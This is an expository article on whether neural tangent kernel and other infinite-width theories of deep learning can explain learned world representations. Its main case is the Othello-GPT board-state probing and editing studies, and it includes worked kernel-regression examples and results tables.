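# Can kernel and infinite-width theories of deep learning explain learned world representations?

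## Kernels, very wide networks and the question

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training tunes them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Mathematicians can fully analyse this process only in special cases, of which the best understood is the very wide network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's layers grow wider without limit, and under a particular scaling of the weights, training becomes a version of kernel regression, a much older statistical method with a thoroughly developed theory. Their proof centres on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

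A separate line of research studies the internals of trained networks. It has found that some models trained only to continue sequences also encode the situation behind the sequence, which is called a world representation. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, whose internal activations encode the position on the board. These findings are hard to reconcile with NTK theory, because the internal features of a network that obeys the theory do not change from their random initialization.

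### Sequence models, activations and features

A sequence model takes a string of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. At every position in the training data, a loss function compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next token is the only label, so a model trained on Othello games receives moves such as "d3, c5" but never a picture of the board.

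The hidden layers sit between the input and the output. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes them on. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds attention, a step that lets the calculation at one position use information from other positions in the sequence. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations. Each neuron produces one activation, and the number of neurons is the layer's width.

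A feature is a function of the input computed by a hidden neuron or by a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the neurons in a hidden layer. For example, one neuron might respond to a particular opening move, and a weighted sum of two hundred neurons might be large whenever black holds a corner. The weights beneath a feature determine it completely, so it changes only if they change. Before training, those weights are random, so the features are random functions.

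### Kernel regression

A kernel is a fixed function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by weighting training examples with such scores. A small case shows the whole method. Let the inputs be single numbers, and let similarity halve with every unit of distance, so that K(x, x′) = 2^(−|x − x′|). There are two training points: at x = 0 the target is 6, and at x = 2 it is 9. The prediction has the form

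f(x) = a₁ K(x, 0) + a₂ K(x, 2)

and the weights a₁ and a₂ must make it correct at both training points. Each point has similarity 1 to itself and ¼ to the other, which gives two equations, a₁ + a₂/4 = 6 and a₁/4 + a₂ = 9. The solution is a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 8.

| Input x | K(x, 0) | K(x, 2) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
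| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/256 | 0.035 |

A straight line through the same two points would give 7.5 at x = 1. The kernel gives 6, and by x = 10 its prediction is almost zero, because that input is similar to neither training point. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but they extend the fit differently to inputs outside the training set. In a kernel method, the kernel determines that extension.

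If X is the list of training inputs and y is the list of their targets, the general formula is f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y. The row K(x,X) contains the similarity of the new input x to each training point, and the matrix K(X,X) contains the similarities among the training points. Multiplying y by the inverse of K(X,X) gives the weights and corrects for training points that resemble one another and would otherwise count twice.

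Kernel regression is also a way of fitting a linear model, and the argument about world representations depends on this second description. Every valid kernel is an inner product, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ turns an input into a list of numbers, possibly an infinitely long one. Kernel regression fits a linear function of φ(x), with one coefficient for each number in the list. It doesn't change φ, which is fixed in advance, either by a person or by a random draw.

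### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for their initial random values. If training moves the parameters only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here f₀(x) is the output of the untrained network. The gradient ∇f₀(x) has one entry per parameter, which states how fast the output on x would change if that parameter rose. The right-hand side can be a very complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. So it is a linear model of the kind just described, with φ(x) = ∇f₀(x), and its kernel is

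K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′)

This is the NTK at initialization. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) starts from the fact that a small gradient step on training example x′ changes the output on x by an amount proportional to K(x, x′). Two inputs are similar, in the NTK's sense, if training on one changes the output on the other.

The kernel can change during training. For example, the network f(x) = v·u·x has one hidden neuron and two parameters, u and v. Its gradient with respect to (u, v) is (vx, ux), so K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)·x·x′. With u = 1 and v = 2, the similarity of inputs 1 and 3 is 15. If training moves v to 3 while u stays at 1, the similarity becomes 30. A kernel computed at the start would therefore be a poor guide to how this network continues to learn.

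Suppose, though, that the kernel does hold still, that the loss is the squared error, that K(X,X) has an inverse, and that training runs to convergence. Then the trained network has a closed form:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The bracket on the right contains the untrained network's errors on the training examples. The inverse matrix turns those errors into one weight per example, and multiplying the weights by K(x,X) gives the correction to add to the untrained network's output at the new input. In the example above, suppose the untrained network outputs 1, 3 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The errors at the two training points are then 5 and 5, the weights are 4 and 4, and the prediction at x = 1 is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 instead of the earlier 6. A different random start would give a different prediction at x = 1, but the predictions at the training points are always 6 and 9.

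*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) handles training that stops at time t by inserting a factor I − e^(−ηK(X,X)t) in front of the bracket, where η is the learning rate. This factor makes errors shrink at different speeds along different eigenvectors of K(X,X). In the two-point example the eigenvalues are 1.25 and 0.75, so the part of the error that the two points share shrinks faster than the part on which they differ. The spread is much larger on real data. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The network therefore fits the first eigenvector, which is nearly a constant function, about forty times faster than the second.

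### What the 2018 theorems cover

Jacot and colleagues study fully connected networks. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance one, and divide the weighted sums entering each layer by the square root of the width of the layer below. Their results depend on this scaling. In their first theorem, they prove that the NTK at initialization, which depends on the random draw in a finite network, converges to a deterministic kernel as the hidden layers grow wider. This kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights. In their second theorem, they prove that the NTK stays at that limit during training, over any fixed stretch of time.

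The proofs take the widths to infinity one layer after another and assume a finite dataset, continuous-time gradient descent and, for the second theorem, a smooth nonlinearity. The paper's experiments use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has a kink, and the paper comments that smoothness does not seem strictly necessary. The second theorem also needs the accumulated push from the loss to stay bounded. Squared loss meets this condition, but the theorem also covers other losses that do, and only the closed formula requires squared loss. The inverse in that formula exists, for example, when the inputs are distinct points on a unit sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

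A very wide network can learn while its kernel stays nearly fixed, because each neuron's activation changes very little but the changes add up in the output. Yang and Littwin work through a case much like the following one. A network with a single hidden layer of n neurons computes f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ σ(uᵢx), where σ is the nonlinearity. The gradient also contains the factor 1/√n, so one training step changes each activation by an amount of order 1/√n. The output sums n of these changes, each multiplied by another 1/√n, so it changes by an amount of order n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. The changes add up because each activation moves in the direction that, given the sign of its output weight, brings the output closer to its target. With ten thousand neurons, each activation changes by about a hundredth, and the output still moves all the way to its target.

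The NTK of this network is

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [σ(uᵢx) σ(uᵢx′) + vᵢ² σ′(uᵢx) σ′(uᵢx′) x x′]

which is an average over neurons. At initialization the law of large numbers makes the average settle on a fixed value. During training it stays there, because no single neuron moves appreciably. Jacot and colleagues checked this with four-layer networks: after 200 steps the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 and hardly at all at width 10,000.

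A sequence model such as Othello-GPT differs from this setting in its loss and its architecture. The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, which has no comparable closed formula. As long as the NTK stays constant, the output is still f₀(x) plus a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, with weights that accumulate during training. But the linear approximation is less reliable with cross-entropy. For squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold, Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between a network and its linearization shrinks like 1/√n as the width n grows, at every point in training. With cross-entropy, some outputs keep growing, and in their experiments the gap could become much larger late in training.

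Yang and Littwin extended the frozen-kernel result to every network that their formalism can express, including transformers, so Othello-GPT being a transformer is not enough reason to dismiss the theory. However, their proof holds depth, data and training time fixed while width goes to infinity. This restriction matters because Lee and colleagues found that the linearization error falls with width but rises with dataset size, and developers generally train larger models on more data.

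### The Gaussian-process limit

An older result describes the random function f₀ that training starts from. An untrained network's output is a sum of many independent random contributions, so by the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean and its kernel, which here is the covariance of the outputs at two inputs, specify it completely. Radford Neal derived this result for one hidden layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks with a recursion that computes each layer's kernel from the one below. Bayesian inference with such a process again yields a kernel-regression formula, but with a different kernel from the NTK. For the one-layer network above, this kernel is the limit of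 the first term in the average, σ(uᵢx) σ(uᵢx′), which compares the hidden activations of two inputs. Training only the output weights, with the hidden layers frozen at their random values, leads to exactly this kernel. The NTK's second term comes from training the layer below.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, showed that under the usual scaling an attention layer becomes Gaussian only if the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) also goes to infinity. A single head stays non-Gaussian however wide it is. An alternative scaling avoids this problem, but with independently drawn weights it makes attention at initialization a plain average over positions. "The infinite-width transformer" can therefore refer to different limits, and claims about it should specify which one.

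### Lazy training without width

A large output scale can freeze a model's kernel, as large width can. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy training" for any run in which a model stays close to its linearization throughout training, and they trace it to scale. If a model's output is multiplied by a large constant α, a small change in the parameters is enough to reach the target, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a small change.

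A model with one parameter demonstrates this. Let h(w) = w² − 1, with w starting at 1, where the output is zero, and let the target be 1. Without rescaling, training must move w to 1.414, which raises the slope of h by 41%. The linearization at w = 1 predicts 1.5. When the output is multiplied by α = 100, w only has to reach about 1.005. The slope changes by about 0.5%, and the linearization predicts the final w to within about 0.00001.

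Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion for squared loss. Training is lazy when

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

is much smaller than one, with all three quantities measured at initialization. In the example κ is 0.5 without rescaling and 0.005 with α = 100. The recipe requires an initial output at or near zero, since otherwise α magnifies the starting error along with everything else. When the initial output is exactly zero, they prove that over a fixed training time the gap between the rescaled model and its linearization shrinks like 1/α. One can arrange the zero by subtracting the untrained network's output, or by pairing each neuron with a twin whose output weight has the opposite sign.

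In this view, the wide network is a special case. In a two-layer network with m neurons and a multiplier α(m) on their sum, training becomes lazy whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. The customary multiplier 1/√m meets this condition, but 1/m does not and instead leads to the mean-field limit, in which the neurons' weights still change appreciably during training. For deep networks of width N, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) show in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that, with the learning rate adjusted to match, a training step changes the input to each hidden neuron by about 1/(α√N). Setting the extra multiplier α to 1/√N cancels the effect of width, and this rescaling is the basis of the maximal update parametrization (muP). Infinite width therefore implies fixed features under the NTK's scaling, but not under every scaling.

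Chizat and colleagues doubted that lazy training explains why neural networks work well, and they tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, a common image network, classified 89.7% of the test images correctly under standard training and 61.7% when a multiplier of ten million forced it into the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps probably overstate the accuracy lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning that learning is extremely slow in some directions. A method built on random features not designed to imitate these networks scored 84.2%. The experiment is good evidence that the successful networks were not in the lazy regime, but weaker evidence about how accurate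 a well-chosen fixed kernel could be.

### Where a world representation would have to come from

In the kernel regime, the linear model's features are the entries of ∇f₀(x). The entries for the output weights are the activations of the last hidden layer, up to scale. The others combine activations with signals passed back from the output. All of these entries come from the untrained network, so Lee and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, describe such training as a random-features method. In their appendix, Jacot and colleagues call it "somewhat counterintuitive" that hidden activations stop changing as width grows, because hidden layers are generally assumed to exist to learn good representations of the data. They explain that many tiny changes together have a large effect on the output.

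Does this collective effect change the representation? St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, think the label "lazy" hides the movement of the layer as a whole. In their experiments, the movement of individual neurons vanishes with width, but the total length of the layer's movement does not. This fits the counting argument, since n movements of size 1/√n form a vector of length about one. But the layer's activation vector also grows with width, to a length of about √n, so the layer still barely moves relative to its size.

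The theory explains how a very wide network can fit its training data even though its hidden neurons barely change in what they respond to, and it predicts the network's outputs on new inputs. Othello-GPT started with random weights, and researchers could decode the state of the board from its activations after training. If a trained network is a kernel machine whose features are fixed at random initialization, where does an internal model of the domain come from?

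## Board states found inside game-trained sequence models

Board games are convenient for studying world representations because researchers can compute the exact board state from the moves and compare it with a network's activations. In 2021, Toshniwal and co-authors trained a language model on chess transcripts and concluded from its predicted moves that it tracked the position, but they did not examine how its activations might encode it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined the activations of a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games for a network to memorize.

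### Othello-GPT and its training

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour.

A list of moves doesn't record these colour changes. For example, the tile D5 (row D, column 5) starts out white. If Black opens with C5, D5 lies between the new disc and Black's disc at E5, so it turns black. If White replies with C6, D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and White's disc at E4, so it turns white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, but the transcript contains only "C5, C6". It is much easier to work out whether a tile is empty, because a tile outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list.

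Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and every layer produces 512 activations per move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. The token vectors start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and a second version on championship games, of which they had only about 140,000.

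They then measured how often the network's most probable next move was illegal in games outside the training set. The rate was 0.01% after training on synthetic games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorized transcripts. Every Othello game opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, so they withheld a quarter of the game tree by training another copy on 20 million games that did not begin with C5. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, which rules out memorized transcripts. Some test positions may not have been new, however, because the withheld games share some positions with the training games. For example, the order C5, C6, D6 leads to the same board as D6, C6, C5.

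### What the probes recovered

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training separate probes on each layer's activations at the latest move of a partial game. For each tile, a probe gives probabilities for black, white and empty. The linear probes take weighted sums of the 512 activations, and the nonlinear probes first pass the activations through a small hidden layer. For the random-network baseline, they trained both kinds of probe on a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of tiles that the probes misclassified on held-out data.

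| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, synthetic games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
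| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 47% of tiles, because 53% are empty. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong on about 23.5%. The linear probes did only slightly better than this on the trained network, and both kinds of probe came close to it on the untrained one. An untrained network therefore seems to preserve information about which tiles are occupied, but little about their colours. The trained network also encodes the colours, but with these labels only the nonlinear probes could recover them.

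However, a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the probe, not the network, worked out the board. The untrained network provides some evidence against this. Its activations also contain information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe misclassified a quarter of the tiles. If the probe could derive colours from any scrambled record of the moves, it should have done so there. But training might have arranged that record in a more convenient form without completing the calculation, so a successful linear probe would be better evidence that the network worked out the board.

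### Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, obtained that evidence by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts Black's and White's moves in turn, and a legal move for either player must trap the opponent's discs. Nanda et al. therefore labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. With these labels, linear probes on the original network reached 90.9% accuracy at the earliest layer they tested and 99.6% at the best. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0% in their tests.

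Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is m × p. Suppose the activations encode m along one direction and p along another. No weighted sum of m and p equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails, while a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product and succeeds. The earlier results follow from a linear encoding that the original black and white labels obscured.

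Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained an 8-layer network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and obtained almost the same figures, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three. Their linear probes stayed near 75% with the black and white labels. They also found attention heads that attend almost entirely to one player's moves, which fits an encoding based on whose turn it is.

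Nanda and colleagues traced some of the computation behind this encoding. Their probe distinguished empty tiles from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it. The attention heads in the first layer copy information about past moves to the current position, which is almost all the information needed to identify empty tiles. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and a linear probe for these reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97% in the later layers.

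Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is harder to accept. They report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, whereas Li and colleagues' figures correspond to 71% to 73%. Nanda and colleagues also report 61.8% for a guess that ignores the network and picks each tile's most common state at each turn, and a well-fitted probe should do at least about as well. Their low probe accuracy probably reflects how they fitted or scored the baseline, and it's poor evidence about how much information a random network retains. Li and colleagues' baseline is the better guide, but they ran it only with the black and white labels.

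### Editing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but the network might never use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. To find out whether the network's predictions depend on the board, researchers have to change the encoded board and see whether the predictions change to match.

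Li and colleagues did this with their nonlinear probes. They gave the network a partial game and stopped the computation at a chosen layer. The probe's output at the latest move gave the current board, and they chose one tile to change, for example from white to black. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector x by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the board they wanted, and α is the step size. They repeated the step until the probe's output showed the altered tile, then put the edited vector back into the network and computed the next layer.

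Editing one layer was not enough because the next layer also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves, and it partly restored the original disc. In one example, the researchers flipped C4 at layer 5, and the probe at layer 6 showed it flipped back. They therefore repeated the edit at every remaining layer. After some further edits, the later layers no longer reversed the change.

To evaluate an edit, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves among these and the legal moves missing from them. If the edit should make one move illegal and another legal, a network whose predictions didn't change would score two errors.

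They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. Editing layers 4 to 8 worked best, with an average of 0.12 errors on the reachable positions, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the altered board. On the unreachable positions, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No game in the training data could have contained an unreachable position, so the network can't have learned a specific response to it. The gradient also came only from the probe, which had no information about legal moves, so the edits were not directly optimized to produce correct predictions.

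Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which tiles each prediction depended on, flipping tiles one at a time and recording how much the probability of a given move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other tiles also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

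Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with vector addition. A linear probe has a direction in activation space for each label of each tile, and they added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc from the encoded board, left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These edits work at least as well as an optimized change to 512 numbers while giving the experimenter much less freedom, which is strong evidence that the network uses the directions the probe found.

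However, a probe can recover the board from a network that does not use it to choose moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller networks, some as small as one layer with one attention head, which still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from a one-layer network about as accurately as from the first layer of an 8-layer network. But when they edited the one-layer network's representation of the board, its predictions did not change to match. In a network with four layers and one head, the edits worked much as they did in the full-sized network. Even there, edits to a single layer worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were at or near their most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board information before those layers.

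### Chess and other architectures

Adam Karvonen extended the work to chess in 2024, with a model trained on transcripts of real games one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the position of the pieces from the model's activations, and he could alter its moves by changing the encoded position. He also found that the activations encode an estimate of the players' skill, which isn't part of the board state but helps predict human moves.

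Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy (a best case, not an average) for all seven in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they found that different models learned highly similar board features. The models differ considerably in design; for example, only T5, Bart and Flan-T5 have a separate encoder for the input. The finding therefore does not seem to depend on the particular network that Li and colleagues trained, so an explanation that relied on some peculiarity of that network would be of little use.

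### One board or many partial rules

In the usual account of Othello-GPT, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes from earlier work, the network first computes the board state and then uses it to find the legal moves. But the network can't compute the board state as a person might, by starting from the opening position and updating it after every move. Each update would need the result of the previous one, and a game can last 60 moves while the network has only 8 layers.

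Nanda and colleagues also found that the network does not always work out the full board before it finds the legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which their probes had all 64 tiles right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. The result held when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, and when they required only the tiles that make the legal moves legal. Near the end of a game, most empty tiles are legal moves, so the network may rely on simpler cues. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 for no edit. They suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that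 it makes a rough prediction early and later uses the board to correct it.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 proposed that the model's encoding of the board is the sum of many partial rules. One neuron in an early layer roughly implements the rule that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 shift towards "yours". The rule is often right, because a disc on the edge tends to capture the discs in line with it. It is wrong when those tiles already belong to the other side. Other neurons then have to outweigh it, and the encoded board takes more layers to become correct. The rule applies only to that part of the board, so the same pattern one column over needs its own neuron.

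The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. Many neurons in the later layers respond to a small set of patterns that make one particular move legal, such as a row of opposing discs with a friendly disc at the far end. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that no single neuron is decisive. They could not rule out that the network also runs a more compact algorithm alongside these rules.

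Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for features in the network's activations without choosing labels first. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few active features, and compared those features with the state of each tile. In the first layer, the features that best matched tile states were concentrated on the corners and edges of the board. In layers 2 and 4, they also covered the central tiles, which change colour often.

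Du and colleagues also found features in layers 2 to 4 that were active when a tile was stable, meaning no later move could flip it. These features varied with the autoencoder's random seed. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a "stability" feature may combine simpler ones, such as particular arrangements of edge and corner discs. This would fit a network that encodes many local regularities, but the variation between seeds makes it hard to tell which features come from the network and which come from the autoencoder.

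The linear probes amount to a separate classifier for each of the 64 tiles, so they would work equally well if the network had 64 unrelated encodings. They therefore do not show whether the network represents one unified board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes leave out.

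### Testing whether the implied board is consistent

Another approach tests whether a network's predictions are consistent with any single board, without examining its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their compression test compares two move sequences that lead to the same state. Since C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board, a network that tracked the board perfectly would allow exactly the same continuations after both. Their distinction test compares two sequences that lead to different states. For example, Black may play D6 after C5, C6 but not after C5, C4, and the network's predictions should reflect this difference.

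The difference between two states may appear only several moves later. The distinction test therefore compares the shortest continuations that actually separate the two states with those that separate them according to the network. This is stricter than counting illegal next moves, because a network can confuse two boards that allow nearly the same next moves and still almost always produce a legal one. Late Othello positions are an example, because so many of the empty tiles are legal moves.

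According to Du and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues showed that sequence models often fail to recover the full structure of their domain even when they predict the next token well. Du and colleagues also note that models trained on synthetic data such as random walks sometimes did better than models trained on real data on tests of whether they had recovered this structure. The gap between the two versions of Othello-GPT fits this pattern, although the championship version also had far less data.

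*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It calls a model sound if the move it chooses is valid after every valid sequence that has a continuation, so one counterexample is enough to fail. Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01% is one illegal choice in about 10,000 predictions, or roughly one in 170 full games. This is an excellent average on random games, but it means the network is not sound, and a search for difficult sequences could find a much higher rate. Occasional errors are natural for a large collection of rules whose combined output is nearly always correct, whereas a program that updated an exact board would never make them.

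### A definition of a world model

Whether such a network has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) base their definition on internal activations rather than performance. Their example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. It would predict every board perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game.

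In their definition, W is the world, here a game in progress, and an observation function α turns it into the data that the network receives, here the list of moves. The function f₁ is the part of the network that turns the data into activations at some layer. A world model M is a simplified version of the world, such as the board state. The activations contain M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

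φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. In other words, reading the board from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the game. For Othello-GPT, g is the linear probe. The restriction to simple functions matters, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the board from almost anything that preserves the moves.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function can obtain it directly from the input. It is emergent if no simple function can obtain it from the output. It is causal if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by editing the world model.

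Which tiles are empty is a linear function of the move list, so this part of the board state does not meet the learned condition. The tiles' colours are a better candidate because they depend on flips. As a control, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a simple probe still succeeds. This is the random-network baseline again, and it is the control most directly relevant to kernel theories.

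Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe with the input itself instead of with a random network. Garg's floor is the best score available from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg revisits four influential probing studies, including the work on Othello, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims hold up, while the text itself largely explains others. For Othello, one could set the floor with a board on which no disc ever flips, so that each keeps the colour of the player who placed it. This floor would be high, because many discs in a real game still have their original colour. If a probe closed most of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, the network would have to encode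 most of the effect of the flips, not just who played where. Such a score would not show how the network computes the flips, and Garg's method does not test whether the network uses the result.

Othello-GPT plausibly meets the 2025 definition of a learned, emergent and causal world model, at least approximately. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also accept that the network relies on brittle heuristics in its predictions. They conclude that when equations like the one above hold only approximately, the world model explains only part of a network's behaviour. The partial rules are compatible with the encoded board, since the network may use the rules to compute the board.

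How the board is built matters a great deal for a theory with fixed features. A single feature that gave the colour of D5 correctly after every legal game would depend on the order of up to 60 moves, and it would have to be present, at least roughly, among the random functions with which training starts. The rule about A4 depends only on whether the latest move was A4 and whether B4 and C4 have appeared, all of which are easy to obtain from the move list. A random hidden layer is much more likely to contain a rough version of this rule than of the finished board, and a linear model on fixed features can add up many such rules with suitable weights. However, the edits show that later layers take the encoded board as an input and compute the legal moves from it, even for boards that no game could produce. A theory that obtained the board as a weighted sum at the end of the network would still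 have to explain how the sum came to exist in the middle, where the rest of the network could use it.

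## The case that a fixed kernel cannot account for them

The main objection to kernel theory as an explanation of Othello-GPT is that a network in the kernel regime keeps the features it had at random initialization, and a random neuron is very unlikely to respond to the colour of a disc on an Othello board. The strength of this objection depends on what a linear model can compute from a very large number of random features, and mathematicians have worked out limits on that for some kinds of target function.

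### Why hidden neurons stand still

The one-layer network described earlier can change its output substantially while each hidden activation changes by only about 1/√n. The same is true of deeper networks because of how gradients propagate backwards through the layers.

In a deep network with n neurons in every hidden layer, weights drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and every weighted sum divided by √n, each hidden neuron's gradient is of order 1/√n. The gradient here is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation rises. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, it equals the neuron's output weight divided by √n, so it is of order 1/√n. A neuron one layer below affects the output through all n neurons above it. Each route contributes the product of a connection of order 1/√n and a gradient of order 1/√n, which is of order 1/n. The n contributions have random signs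 and largely cancel, so their sum is of order √n × 1/n = 1/√n. The same calculation applies to every layer below.

A step of gradient descent changes each activation by an amount of order 1/√n, roughly in proportion to its gradient. As in the one-layer network, each change moves the output by about 1/n in the same direction, so together the n changes move it by an amount of order one.

| Neurons per layer | Change in each activation | Each neuron's effect on the output | Total change in the output |
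|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, is based on this calculation. (GP stands for the Gaussian-process limit, where fitting the data also leaves the distribution of hidden features unchanged.) A commenter, johnswentworth, objected that one training step proves little, because fitting the data takes many. The post's author replied that the original NTK paper proves the result for longer training too, and johnswentworth accepted this. He still doubted that it rules out feature learning, since some weighted sums of neurons change by a fixed amount even in the limit.

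### The rare-feature argument

If training never changes what hidden neurons compute, a neuron that detects cars after training must have detected them before. The post's author considers this extremely unlikely for any fairly complex function, and concludes that NTK theory leaves out how hidden neurons come to represent useful properties of the data. The author credits the argument to Greg Yang, whose work on feature learning in infinite-width networks also tests it on word embeddings.

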